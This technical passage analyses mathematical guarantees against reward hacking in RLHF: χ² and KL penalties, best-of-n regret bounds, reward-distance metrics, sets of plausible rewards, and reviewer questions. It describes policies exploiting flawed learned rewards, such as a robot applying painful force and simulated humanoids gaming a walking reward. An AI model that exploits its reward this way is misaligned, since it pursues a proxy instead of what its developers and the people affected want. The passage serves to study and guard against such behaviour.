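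The χ² penalty was also easier to tune. Its median beat the reference policy at five of the nine strengths tested, covering a hundredfold range, while the KL penalty's median beat it at only two neighbouring strengths. This matters because Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best strength using the stand-in for the true reward, which a developer would not have.

These runs don't test the theorem directly. The theorem subtracts a multiple of √χ², but the runs penalised χ² itself, and the reported results are true rewards and win rates, not values of the lower bound.

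Single responses are an easy case because, in a single decision, divergence between action probabilities is the same as divergence between occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two KL divergences also agree when a model generates text token by token. In environments that change over many steps, however, small changes in action can lead to very different states. In the glucose task, policies trained with either action penalty performed slightly worse than the reference policy, while the occupancy penalty did much better. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty from a broad class based on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in general. They expect the difference to matter for language models trained on long conversations or tool use.

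### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also use a reward model without further training the policy. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. No response becomes more than n times as likely as before, so χ² is at most n − 1 and the loss relative to the reference policy is at most ε√(n − 1). With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 standard deviations for n = 101 and 1 standard deviation for n = 10,001.

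Recent work measures regret against any comparison policy, which may be much better than the reference policy. The result then also depends on the coverage C, which is the ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over responses from the comparison policy. With the definition of χ² used above, C = 1 + χ². *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a regret bound for best-of-n when n is at least a constant times C · log(R_max/ε), where R_max is the largest possible reward. It also proves that best-of-n cannot in general achieve an error smaller than order ε^(2/3).

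A rough argument explains the exponent. By Markov's inequality, the comparison policy gives at most C/n of its probability to responses that it makes more than n times as likely as the policy being sampled does. A sample of n responses may miss these, which loses up to C/n in expected reward if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Errors on the response that best-of-n returns can add a loss of up to about ε√n. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total loss C/n + ε√n is smallest when n is about (2C/ε)^(2/3), where it is proportional to C^(1/3) · ε^(2/3). With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best n is about 160 and the total loss is 0.19. At n = 10,000 the total is about 1, which is the whole range of the reward.

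*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) restates two further results from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. First, the regret of best-of-n can grow in proportion to ε√n, up to logarithmic factors, so drawing more responses can make the outcome worse. Second, no method that only samples from the reference policy and scores the samples can guarantee a regret below ¼ · ε√C. A method that accepts or rejects samples according to a χ² penalty reaches this limit up to a constant factor. Reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 improves the guarantee for best-of-n by a factor of 100 and the guarantee for the χ² method by a factor of 1,000.

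Jain and colleagues add random noise of scale σ to the scores before choosing the best of n responses. The noise also protects the privacy of the people who supplied the preference data. As n grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that a KL penalty of strength σ would give. They prove that with σ = ε/√C, the regret is at most 3ε√C in the limit of large n. But the required n grows exponentially with R_max/σ, and they assume that the reward model's errors are normally distributed.

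That assumption rules out the rare response. Under normal errors, the noisy method's average overestimate approaches ε²/σ, which is 0.0003 for ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.3. The KL policy in the earlier comparison of penalties has the same ε and σ, but the learned reward overestimates its responses by 6.5 on average. Jain and colleagues write that their qualitative conclusions hold without normal errors, but this formula no longer holds in that case.

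### A language-model score called STARC

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) report a STARC score for rewards inferred from language models. They fine-tuned models of 135 to 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. For each model family, they then tried to recover that reward from 20,000 pairs of outputs, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. Their method gives extra weight to pairs that the inferred reward misclassifies or scores almost equally.

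The appendix to the paper defines the score as

the minimum, over a > 0 and any b, of the average of (L − a·T − b)²

This is the squared error that remains after rescaling and shifting the true reward to fit the learned one. If the rewards have a positive correlation ρ on the sampled outputs, the score equals Var(L) · (1 − ρ²). Otherwise it equals Var(L). It fails the definition of a STARC metric in several ways:

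- Multiplying the learned reward by 0.1 divides the score by 100, although the order of policies stays the same.
- The exact opposite of the true reward gets the same score as an unrelated reward of equal variance.
- Swapping the two rewards changes the score unless their variances are equal.
- For three rewards of variance 1 at angles of 0°, 30° and 60°, the neighbouring scores are 0.25 each, but the score between the outer two is 0.75, which breaks the triangle inequality.

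The score is therefore neither sound nor complete. Scaling down the exact opposite of the true reward brings the score arbitrarily close to zero, while normalised regret can still reach 1. Scaling up a reward that is only slightly wrong makes the score arbitrarily large without increasing the regret. Dividing the score by Var(L) and taking the square root would fix every fault except one. The result is sin θ up to 90° and 1 beyond that, so an unrelated reward and the exact opposite of the true reward would both get the maximum score of 1.

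The paper's main text gives a different formula, which subtracts the average score, divides by the sum of absolute values, and adds up the absolute differences. This would be a STARC metric if the sampled outputs were the only possible responses to a single prompt. With many prompts, subtracting one overall average does not remove each prompt's constant, so the formula would again give a small distance in the earlier example of opposite rankings.

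Patel and colleagues report results from 0.628 to 0.850 but do not say which formula they used. If they used the one in the main text and the scores were roughly normally distributed, these values correspond to angles of about 37° to 50°. The paper is also inconsistent about which method did best. According to the text, the variant that finds failures without labels had the lowest score, and reductions reached 24 percent. But in the table, the two versions of that variant have the highest scores, 0.822 and 0.850, compared with 0.709 and 0.686 for the corresponding standard methods. The largest reduction in the table is 11 percent, for a variant that uses labels.

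In the paper, fine-tuning on rewards from the new method reduced the rate of toxic output to about 6 percent, compared with 9 percent for standard inferred rewards and 4 percent for rewards from the classifier itself. This is more direct evidence for the method, and it doesn't rely on either formula. Even a corrected score, used as the basis for a reward ball, would cover only policies restricted to the sampled outputs, because two rewards that agree on the sample are at distance zero however much they differ on other text.

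## Deciding whether a ball is the right set of plausible rewards

The value of a guarantee over a ball of rewards depends on how well the ball matches the set of plausible true rewards. That set depends on what caused the errors in the learned reward, and another shape may match it better. The worked examples below are original unless the text names a source.

### What a ball has in its favour

Describing a ball takes one number, its radius. Describing a general ellipsoid takes 4,656 numbers in an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, where rewards can differ in 96 dimensions. Developers can publish a radius, argue about it and compare it with the radius for another reward model.

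A ball also ignores harmless differences between reward functions, and the theorems for balls are unusually strong. With the range-based distance, the radius itself bounds normalised regret.

Perhaps the best argument for using a ball is that it requires no theory of why the learned reward is wrong. All the alternatives below depend on such a theory and can fail badly if it is mistaken.

Yu and colleagues think reward distances are particularly suitable when a dataset contains the true rewards. A developer who needs a ball has no such dataset, so they have to guess which errors are possible.

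### Errors that point in particular directions

A ball assigns no probabilities to the rewards inside it, but it allows errors of the same size in every direction, and real errors are rarely that uniform. Suppose a learned reward is correct except that it omits one term, such as a penalty for hitting pedestrians, that is perpendicular to the rest and equally large. The true reward is then 45° from the learned one. A ball centred on the learned reward and large enough to include the true one also allows errors just as large in the other directions, where there is no reason to expect them.

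In 96 dimensions, fewer than one in 10,000 of the rewards in a 10° ball around the learned reward lie within 9° of it. A typical member differs from the learned reward by small, unrelated amounts all over the environment, so most members of the ball are rewards that nobody would hold.

A guarantee depends only on the worst reward in the set, but that reward is strange too. Liu and colleagues derive it for their set of rewards with a given correlation. Apart from a term that depends on the learned reward, it penalises each state-action pair in proportion to the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the reference policy's. It therefore penalises change from the reference policy as such, and it changes whenever the new policy does.

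A variant of the method keeps only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. With five features, the errors have four independent directions instead of 95, and the worst-case reward becomes a short list of weights that a developer can inspect. But if the true reward depends on a feature that was left out, it lies outside the set.

Errors in the learned reward may also tend to go in one direction. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, most documented cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high for some transitions, and correcting a few transitions may be enough to restore near-optimal behaviour. A set of rewards that equal the learned one almost everywhere and are lower for a few transitions would suit such cases better than a ball. It would not suit the glucose-monitoring task, where the hand-written reward is too low for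 the treatments that are best for patients because it counts the cost of treatment.

The centre of the ball can be wrong in a way that more data doesn't fix. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a reward fitted to comparisons of transitions can equal the optimal value function plus a constant. The value function gives the future reward available from each state, so the fitted reward function gives reward for reaching a promising state in itself.

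The paper's example has three states, with true rewards of 0, −1 and M. In state 1, the agent can stay or try to move to state 2, which succeeds with probability ε. In state 2, it can stay or move to state 3, which leads back to state 1. With M = 5 and ε = 0.1, the best policy always moves and earns an average of 0.33 per step.

The fitted rewards are −4.67, −1.33 and 0, up to a constant. They make state 1 look so bad that the best policy under them stays in state 2 forever. That policy earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible. The range-based distance between the fitted and true rewards is 1.8, and exact opposites are 2 apart. A developer who shrank the radius as data accumulated would grow more confident in a ball that excludes the true reward.

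### Objectives that no reward function matches

Every member of a ball is a function of the same states and actions as the learned reward. *Repairing Reward Functions* quotes Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward. Even if the hypothesis is true, this reward could depend on more than the states and actions that a particular developer has recorded.

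Suppose an agent assigns jobs to two clients in an environment with one state, and the developer wants an even split. Any reward function assigns each client a fixed reward per job. If the two rewards are equal, all policies tie, and if they differ, the best policy gives every job to the client with the higher reward. No reward function ranks the even split above both extremes, so even a ball with a radius of 180°, which contains every reward function, has none that represents what the developer wants.

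Adding memory to the state solves this example. If the state records who received the last job, a reward of 1 for choosing the other client makes the agent alternate. But the developer has to know which parts of the past matter, and recording the last 20 jobs takes about a million states. Memory doesn't help with an objective such as keeping the variance between episodes low, because variance can't be calculated by scoring each episode separately and averaging the scores.

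The recorded state may also lack something important. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to see on video. If gentle and painful contact look the same, every function of the images gives them the same reward. A developer could penalize each image by the average harm that accompanies it, but training changes how hard the robot presses, which changes that average.

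There may not be a single true reward. Two raters in that study agreed closely on whether robots had completed their tasks (correlation 0.83), but less closely on whether they had done so naturally (0.54). If two people's rewards are 40° apart, a ball needs a radius of at least 20° to contain both.

### Sets shaped by the evidence

Other sets are meant to allow more error where the evidence is weaker. In the table, L is the learned reward, R is a candidate for the true reward, and d is the change in occupancy measure from the reference policy to the new policy, so the improvement under R is R · d.

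| Set | Members | What fixes its size | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Angle between R and L is at most θ | A radius with outside evidence | At least zero if d is within 90° − θ of L |
| Ellipsoid | (R − L)ᵀ Σ (R − L) ≤ c² | Number of comparisons and confidence level | L · d − c √(dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d) |
| KL set | Average rewards under any distribution Q with KL(Q ‖ p) ≤ ρ | A chosen limit ρ around a posterior p | If p is normal, the mean of R · d minus √(2ρ) standard deviations |
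| Ensemble | Weighted averages of K reward models | Number and variety of models | The smallest improvement under any one model |

The ellipsoid comes from *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), which assumes that rewards are weighted sums of k known features, so R and L become lists of weights. If φ₁ and φ₀ are the features of the two responses in a comparison, Σ is the average of (φ₁ − φ₀)(φ₁ − φ₀)ᵀ over all comparisons. If the compared responses often differ in some feature, Σ is large in that direction and the ellipsoid is narrow there.

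With probability at least 1 − δ, the error measured by Σ after n comparisons is at most a constant times √((k + ln(1/δ))/n). If the data cover the relevant actions, a policy chosen for its worst case in the ellipsoid falls short of the best policy by an amount that shrinks at the same rate. Zhu and colleagues also construct cases in which a policy that simply maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. For language models, the features can be the outputs of a pretrained model with its last layer removed, but developers usually train those features too, which the theory doesn't allow for.

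The coverage condition is essential. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) gives an example with many comparisons of actions 1 and 2, few of actions 2 and 3, and none of actions 1 and 3. Action 3 is best, but the fitted reward favours action 2 with high probability. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty does not correct this, because action 3 appears in fewer comparisons and so gets the larger penalty. A cautious method protects a developer from actions whose rewards are overestimated, but it can still miss a good action that appears in little of the data.

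Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply a similar idea to neural networks. They train a reward model to discard information that doesn't help to predict preferences. Then they measure how far a response's internal representation lies from those of the reference policy's responses, relative to the spread in each direction. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 judged to be exploiting the reward model were outliers by this measure. The tests therefore provide little evidence about faults that GPT-4 would miss. Miao and colleagues also prove that penalising this distance in training is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the same space.

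The KL set starts from a posterior distribution, which describes the developer's uncertainty about the reward after seeing the data. It puts a fixed limit on how far an adversary can move from the posterior, measured by KL divergence, whereas the formula that Hahami and colleagues use penalizes the adversary for each unit of divergence. If the posterior is normal, the average rewards of the distributions within the limit form an ellipsoid, so the two approaches largely coincide. If the posterior gives ten models equal weight, putting all the weight on one of them takes a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, so any higher limit lets the adversary choose the model with the lowest score.

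All this relies on a calibrated posterior. Hahami and colleagues point out that ordinary preference training gives 51 percent and 99 percent preferences the same label, which makes calibration worse. They recommend training losses that preserve the annotators' confidence, such as the squared error of the predicted probability. Their formula also lowers each response's score separately, so the resulting worst case may combine low scores that no single reward function in the posterior would give together.

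An ensemble is the simplest set, but it is usually much too thin. Ten models span at most ten of the 96 dimensions, so the true reward almost certainly lies outside the set. The ensemble is more useful as a warning. If changing the policy lowers its value under one well-trained model, the developer has a reason to pause and investigate.

### Few comparisons of action 2

The three-action example shows how much the shape can matter. Suppose people compare actions 1 and 3 a thousand times and choose action 1 in 881 cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, action 1's reward is then 2 higher than action 3's, give or take 0.19 at 95 percent confidence. They compare actions 1 and 2 only five times and choose action 1 every time.

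Action 1 has at least a 5 percent chance of winning all five comparisons with action 2 only if its reward is at least 0.2 higher. The data don't limit how low action 2's reward could be, so an unrestricted fit would keep lowering it indefinitely. Suppose the developer stops the fit early, with a learned reward of (1, 0, −1), and knows from another source that no action is worth less than −3.

With actions 1 and 3 held at 1 and −1, action 2 can be worth anything from −3 to 0.8. On the circle, these rewards run from 60° on one side of the learned reward to 25° on the other. An arc centred on the learned reward needs a radius of 60° to include them all, so it also includes (0, 1, −1), under which the five results had a probability of 0.14 percent.

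An arc of 25° excludes that reward, but it also excludes (1, −1, −1), which is 30° from the learned reward at the centre. The five results had a probability of 53 percent under (1, −1, −1), compared with 21 percent under the learned reward.

The choice of set affects when training stops. With a radius of 60°, the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues stops training at the policy (2/3, 1/3, 0), because the arc contains rewards that favour action 2. Action 1 is best under every reward in the data-shaped set, so training can safely continue until the policy always takes action 1. If the true reward is (1, −3, −1), stopping early loses 1.33 in expected reward, a third of the true reward's range.

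*Repairing Reward Functions* defines a set of policies that could still be optimal given the data, and here it would contain only action 1. The paper's experiments don't compute this set, because that is intractable for neural networks without further restrictions.

An ellipsoid correctly allows about ten times as much error in action 2's reward as in action 3's. But it is symmetrical, so it puts action 2's reward at 0 ± 2 and again includes rewards that make action 2 the best. With only five comparisons, it is better to use the likelihoods directly.

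The thousand comparisons can also mislead. Suppose the raters share a habit that makes action 3 look 0.5 better than it is, and the true reward is (1, 0, −1.5). The data-shaped set excludes this reward because it allows an error of only 0.19, and more comparisons would shrink that allowance. An arc of 10° includes the true reward, which is only 7° from the learned one. A developer who suspects shared mistakes should therefore widen the data-shaped set by a margin in every direction. This margin is a small ball and needs separate evidence to justify it.

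### Whether distance tracks behaviour

Two studies from 2026 measured EPIC distances on robotics and control tasks and got apparently opposite results. *A Bird's-Eye View* ran four methods for five rounds with ten random seeds and found almost no overall correlation between a reward's distance from the benchmark's own reward and the score of the policy trained on that reward.

On the ten robot-arm tasks, three methods produced rewards at a distance of about 0.2 from the benchmark's, and the fourth produced rewards at about 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. After revision, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in ten.

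*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes vision-language models, which can serve as reward models by scoring how well an image matches a written goal. The fine-tuning uses known structure in the task instead of true rewards. For instance, a pole leaning left should get the same reward as one leaning equally far to the right. Policies learned faster from the fine-tuned rewards, and the EPIC distance to the true reward fell in all four environments. The last column of the table gives the number of simulated preference comparisons that ordinary preference learning needed to match the method.

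| Environment | Distance before | Distance after | Angle after | Comparisons saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.431 | 0.278 | 32° | 5,608 |
| MountainCar | 0.311 | 0.233 | 27° | 670 |
| Reach (robot arm) | 0.344 | 0.313 | 36° | 13,516 |
| ReposeCube (robot hand) | 0.296 | 0.261 | 30° | 8,755 |

With four before-and-after pairs, the study can show that fine-tuning reduced the distance and improved training, but not that the distance predicts training results. Reach had the smallest fall in distance but the largest reduction in comparisons, although tasks differ in how many comparisons they need.

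The kind of reward under test probably explains much of the disagreement. Koussios and colleagues first trained their models on the true reward until policies could partly solve each task, so fine-tuning then removed noise from a reward that was already roughly right. The rewards in *A Bird's-Eye View* are programs written by language models, and these programs may use quite different terms to reach the same goal. That study also kept only the best reward from each round, so it left out most of the rewards whose policies failed, which are the ones a distance ought to detect.

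The two studies also differed in coverage. For three environments, Koussios and colleagues took half of their 2,000 observations from a random policy and half from a policy trained on the true reward. For the cube, they generated 10,000 random rotations. *A Bird's-Eye View* used only competent policies. Neither study deliberately included transitions from policies trained on the reward under test, where reward hacking would be most visible.

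The choice of reference reward may matter most. On the robot-arm tasks, *A Bird's-Eye View* scored a policy by how often it completed the task, but measured distance to a different reward, which gives partial credit for reaching, grasping and placing. A revised reward could therefore match task completion better even as it moved further from that reference.

Some reference rewards are also hackable, so a reward close to such a reference could be far from what people want. Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, and the raters, two of the authors, judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. The distance analysis didn't include these tasks.

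A distance that correlates weakly with training results isn't necessarily flawed. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) evaluates learned rewards by how they rank trajectories and deliberately trains no policies, because it aims to produce rewards that are aligned rather than good for training.

Even the distances Koussios and colleagues achieved would support only a weak guarantee. In the three-action example, where the constant is unusually small, an angle of 27° guarantees only that normalised regret is at most 52 percent. A proper test of a ball would fix one trusted reward, include bad candidates as well as good ones, cover the transitions of policies trained on each candidate, and report the largest regret at each distance.

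### Questions for a reviewer

Suppose a developer claims that reward hacking is under control because the true reward is within 0.2 of the learned one. A reviewer should ask:

- Which metric gives 0.2? It means an angle of 23° on EPIC's scale and 11° for an L2 distance between rewards of length 1. On the range-based scale, it means a loss of up to 20 percent.
- In which environment, and with which discount factor, did the developer measure the distance? Will the agent operate in that environment?
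- Which transitions did the comparison cover? Did any come from policies trained on this reward, and how many involved rare situations with high stakes?
- Which constant converts the distance into regret, and has anyone calculated it for this environment? A proof that some constant exists is not enough.
- Which policies does the claim cover: only the best policy under the learned reward, every policy that training passes through, or only those close to the reference policy?
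- What evidence supports the radius? Would it reveal a mistake that all the raters share, a missing input, or an objective that no reward function can express?
- Is the resulting bound below 100 percent? For a single decision and an EPIC distance of 0.2, the bound based on the polytope's shape is below 100 percent only if the polytope's diameter is less than about 2.6 times its smallest width. With three actions the ratio is 1.15 and the bound is 45 percent. With 100 actions the ratio is 7.1, and the bound rules out nothing.
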